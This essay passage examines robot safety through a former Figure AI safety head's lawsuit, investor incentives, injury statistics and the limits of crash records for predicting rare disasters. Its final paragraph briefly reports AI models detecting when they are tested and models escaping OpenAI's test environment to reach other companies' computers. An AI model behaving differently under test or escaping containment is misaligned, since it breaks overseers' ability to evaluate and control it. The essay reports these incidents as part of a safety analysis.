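Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. He claims that Figure fired him in September, days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid robot to market quickly (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)). He says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

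According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says that Figure AI asked him to prepare a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors, and that he warned executives not to weaken it afterwards. His most relevant allegation is that the company "gutted" the plan in the same month that it closed its big funding round, which he says could have misled the investors.

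Figure AI said that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. Gruendel asked for a jury trial. As of late November 2025, no court had ruled on either account.

If Gruendel is right, the prospect of investment first encouraged safety work because investors were going to look at a safety plan, but the company lost that reason to keep the plan once it had the money. Investors could prevent this by paying in stages and making later payments depend on safety tests, much as Neura's investors tied part of their money to performance targets. If Figure AI is right, the case is an ordinary dispute over a dismissal and provides no evidence about investors.

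Figure AI has forecast that more than 200,000 of its robots will be working in factories and homes by 2029. At that scale, even if only one robot in 10,000 seriously hurt someone each year, there would be about 20 serious injuries a year. With so few injuries, the company could dismiss each as a freak accident, but a regulator with a complete record could find a pattern. That record would need to include the number of robots in use and the hours they worked, or it would have the same gap as the data on Cruise.

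### From injuries to catastrophes

The robot record is good evidence about frequent accidents but poor evidence about events that have never happened. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something hasn't happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If some kind of disaster has not occurred in Waymo's 271 million miles, it could still happen as often as about once every 90 million miles. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace its record could not rule out two such disasters a year.

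Estimating risk from average crash rates also assumes that accidents happen independently. But thousands of robots may run the same software, so a faulty update or a hacker could make many of them fail on the same day, which earlier crash rates would not predict. Such a failure would still harm only people near the machines, so it is a poor model for an engineered pandemic or AI that escapes human control.

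Tests are also more trustworthy for robots than for AI models. Measuring a robotaxi's crash rate shouldn't change how carefully it drives, whereas Anthropic has warned that its models may detect when they are being tested. Officials could also take Cruise's cars off the road within weeks of the first bad collision, because the company needed permits to run them and knew where each one was. By contrast, the AI models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 reached other companies' computers without anyone's permission.
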